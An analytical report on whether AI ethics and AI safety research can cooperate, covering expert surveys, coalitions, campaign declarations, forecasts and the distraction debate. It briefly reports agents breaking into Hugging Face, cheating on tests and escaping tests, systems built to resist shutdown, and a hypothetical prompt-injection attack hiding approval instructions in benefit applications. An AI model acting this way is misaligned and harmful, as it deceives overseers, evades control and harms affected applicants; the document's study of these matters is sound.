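A more political proposal is to treat concentrated power as the common source of AI's harms. A few companies decide what to build and release, and everyone else bears the risk without consenting to it, whether today's models are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence. On this view, ethics and safety researchers should form a coalition to restrain those companies through competition law, liability and control of computing power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise the related question of whether bias in today's systems and a future loss of control could be points on a single scale of unequal power and lost human agency.

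This proposal is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on a forecast, but the right remedy still depends on the size of the expected harm. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 100, and biased decisions and bad jobs cause harm worth 30. Better rules would then make more sense than stopping development. If the expected harm from a catastrophe adds another 200, stopping looks much better. Shared suspicion of AI companies is a reasonable basis for campaigning for particular measures, but it doesn't explain risks that come from outside powerful companies, such as a faulty product from a small hospital supplier or an attack by a criminal using an open model.

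### What safety and security specialists would fund

Planners of a joint programme also have to decide what to fund first. In *Expert Survey*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked areas of technical research on AI's reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers on these topics, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey listed 105 areas grouped into categories, and respondents rated areas in the categories they knew.

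They rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. "Importance" meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. "Tractability" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

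| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
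| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

The order at the top means very little. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had chosen "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. The area now in sixth place, detecting abilities that a model has hidden or that nobody has measured, probably has the best-supported result, because sixteen people rated it and they agreed closely.

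The scoring method also disadvantages some security research. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's parameters, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger, longer programmes for such work, perhaps with government funding.

O'Brien and colleagues excluded areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, and for cooperation between fields these exclusions are the most revealing part of their survey. They removed all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, including auditing and methods for reducing power concentration. Hardly anyone rated these areas, so their exclusion doesn't show that experts thought them unimportant. The researchers had invited roughly similar numbers of specialists for each category, but 84% of those who described their expertise worked in machine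 learning or computer science. The definition of severe harm may have discouraged people from other fields, since a welfare system could ruin thousands of lives without reaching either threshold. The top-ten topic closest to ethics was managing conflicts between values, which four people rated.

### A joint study of one system

A small study could show what the fields would gain from working together. Suppose an AI system reads applications for housing benefit and refers suspicious ones to investigators. Researchers give it 1,000 honest applications from people writing in their first language and 1,000 from people writing in a second language. They add 1,000 fraudulent applications containing hidden text that tells the system to approve them. They then run all 3,000 again with a security filter that refers any document with unusual wording. The results might look like this:

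| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest first-language applicants wrongly referred | 5% | 6% |
| Honest second-language applicants wrongly referred | 6% | 14% |
| Attacks that succeed | 40% | 5% |

A security team working alone would conclude that the filter works very well. An ethics team that audited the system without the filter would find a gap of one percentage point between the groups, which could easily be chance in a sample this size. Only the combined study would show that the filter widens the gap to eight points, far more than chance would explain, because it mistakes second-language writing for attacks. The two teams could then adjust the filter and repeat the test.

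Alignment researchers would want to know why the attacks worked. The system may have mistaken an applicant's text for an instruction from its operator, and its written reasoning might show whether it noticed the conflict. If it noticed and followed the applicant's text anyway, labeling that text more clearly might not be enough to stop the attacks.

An economist could work out whether the filter is worth having. If 50,000 honest first-language applicants and 10,000 honest second-language applicants apply each year, it causes 500 + 800 = 1,300 extra wrongful referrals, which cost €390,000 to investigate at €300 each. If there are 200 attacks a year and each successful one costs €10,000, the filter stops 70 of them and saves €700,000. The net gain is €310,000, or about €240 per extra wrongful referral. If the delay and distress amount to more than that per person, the filter does more harm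 than good.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the main organisation trying to unite the fields. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined IASEAI, reports that a steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024 and that the association became a nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate.

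The association's first conference, held in Paris in February 2025, ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The second, a year later, attracted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. It included a workshop on future collaboration between disciplines, according to *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* by DFKI, a German research centre that helped to organise it.

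These conferences cover a mix of subjects. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 items, including Roytburg and Miller's own study and papers on bias in images and text, AI companies' environmental policies, models' capacity for stealth, and a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. But publishing papers on bias and superintelligence in the same volume may still be compartmentalized coexistence. Roytburg and Miller observed that even IASEAI's call for papers tended to separate safety and ethics topics. Older venues also continue, including the ethics conference AIES, which met in Malmö in October 2026, according to its publisher, AAAI (2026).

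The association's funding sources could affect whether ethics researchers see it as neutral. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) announces a recommended grant of $1.95 million for the association's general work. The institute also published the 2023 pause letter, so some of that letter's critics may distrust an association it funds. Support from a foundation known for work on fairness or labour rights would help the association appear neutral.

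So far the visible results are conferences, members and papers. A benchmark that developers use, or a rise in co-authorship between the fields, would be evidence of closer cooperation. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 16.9% for collaborations between the fields can serve as a baseline, since their data end in 2025, the year of the first conference. If the association is working, that share should rise over the next few years, most of all among people who attended.

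## Joint demands for rules and limits

While researchers were proposing shared benchmarks and conferences, broader groups were asking governments for rules. Their demands vary across six texts from September 2025 to October 2026. Some call for a ban, some for inspectors, and one only for the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary.

### Six texts and their demands

The two earliest demands came out in autumn 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree on which uses and behaviours of AI are too dangerous to permit at all. The Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, concerns AI that would outperform all humans at most mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute organised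 that statement and, in March 2026, launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles.

The next two texts deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement by employees of the leading AI companies, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) is a September statement from civil society groups. The last text, an October open letter described in Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), responds to incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

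| Text | Main demand | Signatories | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Suggests a treaty, national regulators and an international inspection body |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No development of superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Tens of thousands of people | Not specified |
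| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | 33 principles, including a similar prohibition | 908 people and 313 organisations | Independent oversight, liability and some criminal penalties, but no named authority |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,386 company employees | Still to be developed |
| AI Safety Connect statement | Limits on recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely | 22 organisations and nine people, four days after publication | An independent authority and an independently verified threshold |
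| Researchers' letter, reported by Reuters | Containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks, and a registry of serious incidents | About 400 researchers from 34 countries | An international body |

The red lines campaign arguably spans the most research fields. Its signatories include the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the AI industry critic Kate Crawford, the security scholar Dawn Song, and the AI safety researchers Bengio and Russell. However, a few prominent signatories don't show that their fields agree. The campaign also gives only examples of possible red lines, such as AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance, undisclosed impersonation of humans, and systems that copy themselves without permission, and doesn't endorse any particular one.

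The call itself warns of mass unemployment, but none of the examples concerns jobs. A red line on jobs would be hard to draw. Red lines suit hazards that arise from one identifiable act or system, whereas unemployment could come from a million decisions that no one would ban, such as a company replacing ten clerks with software.

The campaign reports that the same six dangers emerged "independently" at all six of its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. One campaign convened all the workshops, so "independently" is too strong, but the list does include both current harms and ones that may never happen.

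### How the Pro-Human coalition formed

The Pro-Human AI Declaration unites groups that seldom campaign together. They wrote it at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it.

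The declaration addresses concerns of each partner. For unions, it calls for shared prosperity and democratic decisions about how AI changes work. For religious and family groups, it includes principles that protect family bonds, faith communities and children whom chatbots might exploit emotionally. For safety organisations, it includes off-switches, a ban on systems designed to resist shutdown, and the prohibition on superintelligence. It also opposes AI monopolies, addictive chatbots and the use of data about people's emotional states, and calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

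Groups can all support a package like this if each values its own part more than it dislikes the rest. For example, if three groups each value their own principle at 10 and each of the other two at −2, the package is worth 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 to every group, so all three sign. But legislatures often vote on one measure at a time. If the first bill contains only the first group's principle, that group gains 10, while the other two lose 2 each and may oppose it. A coalition can therefore agree on a declaration but disagree about the first law based on it.

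Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, published a supplement with its own priorities, including collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It also denies that AI adoption is inevitable and stresses the technology's limitations. Someone could hold these views and still think superintelligence is far off.

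The declaration leaves several disputed questions open. It calls for prosperity to be "shared broadly" but doesn't specify whether through wages, taxes or ownership. It opposes monopolies and calls for oversight bodies to review highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, but doesn't discuss whether such reviews would favour large companies. It takes no position on open-weight models, and the only weapons it mentions are weapons of mass destruction.

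None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, which are central subjects of AI ethics research, although the AFL-CIO supplement does. American conservatives and progressives disagree sharply about how to tackle discrimination, which may explain the omission. So the declaration is better evidence of agreement between political groups than between research fields.

### Opposite forecasts and eleven points of agreement

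Two widely read works from April 2025 contain nearly opposite predictions. In "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, AI automates AI research and then quickly surpasses people. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet.

That July, some of them attended a two-day workshop and tried to find strong disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise they found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which all five revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in late 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay sets out 11 points of agreement, several of which refer to "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work by itself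 at least as well as the best humans.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The next few years | AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, but may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029 | How closely benchmark scores track usefulness at work |
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, but AI would not be a normal technology if it came within a decade | Whether it can be built in a laboratory, or only through long experience in the real world |
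| Long-term effects | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether it will soon matter more than any earlier technology |
| Self-improvement | A rapid, secret gain in capabilities would be dangerous | Whether automated AI research would produce such a gain |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control them autonomously | When, if ever, AI could be trusted with more |
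| Policy | Transparency, outside audits, whistleblower protection, expertise within government, and generally the spread of AI through the economy | How drastic any further measures should be |

Some of these agreements are conditional, so people can share them and still disagree about whether or when the condition will be met. When the essay appeared, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

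The main dispute is about recursive self-improvement. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the "AI 2027" side predicts it will begin within two to ten years and overturn all predictions about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would still need real-world data and experience, which better software can't replace. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, so both sides know which development to watch for.

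Opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. The opponents all expected AI to still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029. AI systems have since made breakthroughs in mathematics, as an OpenAI employee points out in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. The policy agreements have lasted better because they don't depend on a date.

### Why some measures serve several aims

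People with very different forecasts can support the same measure if it would be useful whichever forecast is right. Suppose that incident reporting is worth 2 units, after costs, if AI develops gradually, and 10 if it becomes dangerous quickly. A ban costs 20 in the gradual case, through delayed medicines and lost growth, but is worth 200 in the dangerous one. If p is the probability of the dangerous case, the expected values are

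- reporting: 2(1 − p) + 10p
- ban: −20(1 − p) + 200p.

Reporting has a positive value whatever p is, while the ban is worthwhile only if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Two people who put the danger at 1% and 50% would both want incident reporting, but only the second would want the ban. Other numbers would move the threshold, but one would exist as long as the ban does harm in one case and good in the other.

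Four measures from the joint essay and the campaign texts work in this way:

- Incident reporting can cover a hospital model that misses sepsis as well as an agent that escapes from a test.
- Whistleblower protection helps an employee who knows that a product discriminates, and one who knows that the company has hidden a failed safety test.
- Transparency about safety measures lets customers compare products and makes it harder for a company to conceal a sudden leap in capabilities.
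- Outside audits can test for bias as well as hacking ability.

Under the AI Safety Connect statement, auditors rather than companies would decide what to test, and they would publish their findings independently. Companies may resist this. The October letter proposes eventually making the incident registry public, but attackers could also learn from it.

People may not join a campaign for a measure even when it fits their views. The researchers' letter asks for better containment, which is an engineering remedy. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Someone with that view could well support containment standards, but LeCun did not sign the letter, according to Reuters.

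These measures mostly produce information, which somebody then has to act on. A company could publish a frank account of a dangerous model and release the model anyway. Incident reporting also depends on people having another chance after the first serious mistake.

### For and against a ban on superintelligence

The case for a ban rests on that last assumption. Regulators normally learn from accidents, but if people lose control of a system much more capable than they are, they may not regain control. In Hardin's announcement, Stuart Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. On this view, developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, much as drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it.

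A ban would also solve a problem that the companies themselves describe. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that applied to everyone would leave their relative positions much the same. Dawn reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

The statement's supporters want to keep developing AI tools for medicine, energy and education, so the objection that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits is weaker than it looks. Defining and enforcing a ban is a much bigger problem. Superintelligence is defined by what a finished system can do, so regulators would have to stop developers before they finish one, perhaps at some amount of computing power or some degree of automation in research. They would block useful systems if they set the limit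 too low and act too late if they set it too high. They would also need to inspect data centres around the world, including secret ones. A country that cheated successfully could gain the dominance that others fear.

Someone would also have to decide when scientists had reached a "broad consensus". A stubborn minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely, or a government eager to lift it could appoint agreeable scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating control over it.

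The enforcement problem is a good reason not to rely on a ban today, but also a reason to develop ways to check what laboratories are doing. The company employees requested roughly this. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* notes that their statement does not call for an immediate pause. A supporter of a ban could sign it as a first step, and an opponent could sign it as a precaution.

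Industry is also divided over restrictions. Days before the employees' statement, Nvidia and other large technology firms urged American policymakers not to ban open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body that would test new models before general release.

The American public seems more united. In a March 2026 poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and only 9% disagreed. But it is easy to accept that something dangerous should wait until it is safe, and the result might have been less one-sided if the question had also mentioned possible costs or a rival country that ignored the ban.

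### The UN Global Dialogue and its aftermath

The red lines campaigners hoped the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a list of clear and verifiable limits. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's two chairs, wanted it to "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). Countries signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945.

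Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with a much more modest result. The chairs' summary of the discussions doesn't commit governments to anything. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes included unequal access to AI, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, and the protection of children. Few of these areas of agreement would restrict what a leading laboratory builds.

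Some governments went further on 21 September, when 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). By 24 September, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government behind the declaration, but was still urging these leaders to open negotiations on thresholds and an authority to verify them.

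The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the council for international cooperation and common testing standards. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The centre also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

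By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement on red lines that the campaign wanted by the end of the year, nor had they agreed to an international ban on superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had accepted safety measures in a White House accord in September, but the measures were voluntary and had no formal enforcement mechanism.

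### Laws that cover both kinds of harm

Measures that serve several aims have done better in law. The European Union's AI Act covers present-day and catastrophic harms in one statute. It bans practices such as social scoring and sets requirements, not yet in effect, for AI used in areas like hiring and public benefits. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. The 400 researchers evidently wanted more, since European law can't set containment rules for a laboratory that doesn't sell in Europe.

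California addresses the two kinds of harm in separate laws. A 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biased welfare system would almost certainly fall outside that definition. Another 2025 law requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging suicide.

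New York has also passed a frontier AI law. In September 2026, the sponsors of three such state laws called recent cases of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). California legislators kept transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in their frontier AI bill but removed compulsory outside audits before passing it, so developers there only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

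## Is the agreement superficial or strategic?

Groups that support the same measure may want quite different things from it. Some critics think that most of the agreement between AI ethics and AI safety is like this and will end as soon as there is money to divide or a law to write. Others attribute the agreement to a small, well-funded network, or suspect that people on each side are using the other's concerns for their own purposes.

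### Shared words, different problems

Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical research dominating AI safety was not enough to answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. If they are right, adding "fairness" or "jobs" to a safety agenda changes little while engineers still decide what counts as a solution.

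*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) made a similar complaint about politics. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to communities as well as to humanity. Many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but Chen thought the speech still based policy on the idea of "safe AI". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people cite the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities.

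The research literature partly supports the critics. Explainability means different things in safety and ethics research, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found risks that almost nobody in one of the two fields studies. Safety researchers rarely discuss people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, or the use of algorithms to manage workers. Ethics researchers rarely discuss collusion between AI agents, or models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Roytburg and Miller, who want the fields to work together, concede that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice.

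The best reply is that people with different problems may need the same tool. For example, both fields study machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data. An ethics researcher might use it to remove someone's medical records, and a safety researcher to remove instructions for making a pathogen. Both need to know whether a clever question can still bring the information back, so one good test would serve them both.

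This reply is weaker when the dispute is about the goal. Both fields want to teach models what people prefer, but a better method of learning preferences wouldn't settle whose preferences should count. At the Stanford workshop co-hosted by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that current research wrongly assumes a single set of human desires and needs.

### Competition for money and attention

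Researchers can easily agree that several hazards matter until they have to choose between them. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", according to which the focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalized communities. They call the result "deferred justice", because equity has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative dangers. *Nature* took a similar view in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

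*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the supposed conflict between the two fields centres on the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources, and that it rests mostly on misunderstandings. If there has to be a conflict, Häggström would rather both fields join forces against "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster.

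Whether ethics researchers lose money to work on extinction risk depends on whether the pool of funding is fixed or can grow, and by how much. Suppose funders spend £100 million a year on research into AI's harms, including £80 million on ethics research. Warnings about extinction then attract new donors, and the share going to ethics falls to 45%. If the total has doubled to £200 million, ethics researchers now have £90 million and are better off. If it has grown only to £150 million, they have £67.5 million and good reason to complain. They would break even at a total of about £178 million.

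Some resources can't grow like this. A legislative committee with time for ten AI bills has to drop one to hear an eleventh, and a newspaper has only one front page. Häggström's argument is therefore more convincing about donations than about lawmaking.

One version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then diverts attention from today's harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, and the investment may then have increased worry about extinction. More investment also doesn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms, because companies care about immediate harms that affect their brands.

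### Do warnings of extinction distract the public?

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

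In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. After the reading stage, participants rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

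The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
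| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February, they even made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In June, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

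The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives among that many tests even if the headlines had no effect. The fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

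These experiments test whether a few headlines change what people say immediately afterwards, so they can't show the effects of years of coverage. More importantly, participants could rate every harm highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget must give less to one cause to give more to another. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures, which are closer to real choices, but their main test of the distraction hypothesis used the ratings. A future experiment could ask grant-makers or legislators to divide a fixed sum between causes after reading the headlines.

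*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws the same distinction. According to the review, the experiments are evidence against distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The experimental results and this argument could both be right, because officials might neglect a problem that the public still cares about.

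### The same people and the same funders

A few scientists have convened many of the international meetings on AI safety, and some critics think the whole field is similarly close-knit. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its members maintain this community through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, according to the paper.

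If a company, a university and a ministry issue similar warnings, they may seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, but the people who wrote the warnings can have learned it together. For example, a student might join a reading group and, through the community's career advice, get a job building language models at a technology company, while other members of the group might go into universities or government.

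Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of its organisations and projects. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some grants freed computer science professors from teaching to do this research, and that recipients didn't always ask what ideological project was behind the money. In the same conversation Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the paper, said that nonprofits linked to the movement spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

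Later events support the critics less clearly. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, and the fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the community disappeared within a year, but by 2024 the community was "bigger than ever". So one donor's money can't have been all that held it together, though other donors remained. People with the same worry also tend to seek one another out, whether or not the worry is justified. Agreement from outsiders is more informative, and most members of the UN panel reached similar conclusions.

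The criticism is hardest to answer when it is about which subjects get studied. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on donors in this area, finds that they focus unusually heavily on technical rather than social issues. It also says that some dangers may appear only in the future, so donors get little feedback on whether their strategy works. If a donor pays for 20 studies of deceptive models and one of workplace surveillance, the studies will produce far more evidence about deception, whichever problem is worse. Later reviews may reflect that imbalance even if every study is honest.

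Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's "baggage" by building their own intellectual world outside universities, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

### Who gains from the agreement

The most common accusation about motive is that AI companies stress distant dangers to avoid responsibility for present ones. Gebru and Torres (2024) make a broad version of it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to these movements, and the movements to eugenics. They argue that the AGI movement harms marginalized groups and centralizes power, while using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

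Lazar and Nelson note that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. These choices are better evidence of the companies' priorities than their public statements, but they don't show that the companies doubted their own warnings, since a company might sincerely fear a future catastrophe and still neglect people being harmed now.

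Torres's own account makes a purely cynical explanation less likely. Torres told Hendrix that profit was at most half the explanation for what the leading AI companies do, because ideas about superintelligence had inspired their founders before there was much money to be made. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the acronym is informative. People in the movements it groups together might disagree about AI companies, so membership alone would be poor evidence of anyone's motives.

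The second accusation is that safety groups borrow the language of justice to win support. They are fairly open about this strategy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the movement for raising the alarm before it had built a broadly appealing coalition.

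Choosing the most persuasive of several true messages isn't dishonest. There would be more reason to suspect dishonesty if a group campaigned about lost jobs and then showed no interest in any law to protect workers.

Ethics groups face the opposite charge, that they benefit from the fear of catastrophe. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president of the investment firm Founders Fund, said that confusing existential risk with diversity in AI-generated images "benefits people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The charge is partly true. Harris used the attention around a safety summit to talk about present harms, and the February experiment by Hoes and Gilardi suggests that catastrophe headlines can slightly raise concern about those harms. But a group can benefit from publicity it didn't seek, and present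 harms deserve attention regardless of what first drew the audience.

Evidence of a motive affects how far to trust someone's word. It doesn't show that the person's claim is false. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a company would warn of it 90% of the time whether it was real or not, because the warning makes its product sound powerful. The company's warning then tells us nothing, and the probability stays at 10%. An academic with nothing to gain might warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. That warning raises the probability to

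(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

A company's warning about a risk stops counting as evidence once its self-interest is exposed, but an academic's warning about the same risk still counts. Direct evidence is better than either because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whatever reasons people at OpenAI have for talking about risk, and Amsterdam's welfare model made errors no matter who benefits from publicising them.

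### Four tests

To test whether fields still agree when the categories are narrower, researchers could give half of each field a short list of broad risks and the other half a longer, more specific list. Suppose 40% of alignment researchers and 40% of security researchers choose "dangerous capabilities" from the short list. On the long list, 35% of alignment researchers choose loss of control and 5% choose misuse, while security researchers do the reverse. In that case, the fields would agree on little more than a label. If instead about 20% of each field chose each of the two narrower risks, the agreement would be real.

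Joint authorship is another test, best measured by comparing the share of collaborations that cross between the two fields with the share expected by chance. A simple count of joint papers would mislead because the number of papers on either subject in Roytburg and Miller's data rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so joint papers could multiply without making up a larger share. The comparison with chance is needed because the expected share depends on the fields' relative sizes. If authors choose partners at random, half of all collaborations will cross between two equally large fields, but only 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% will if one field shrinks to a fifth of the total. Deeper agreement would bring the actual share, which was about 17%, closer to the share expected by chance.

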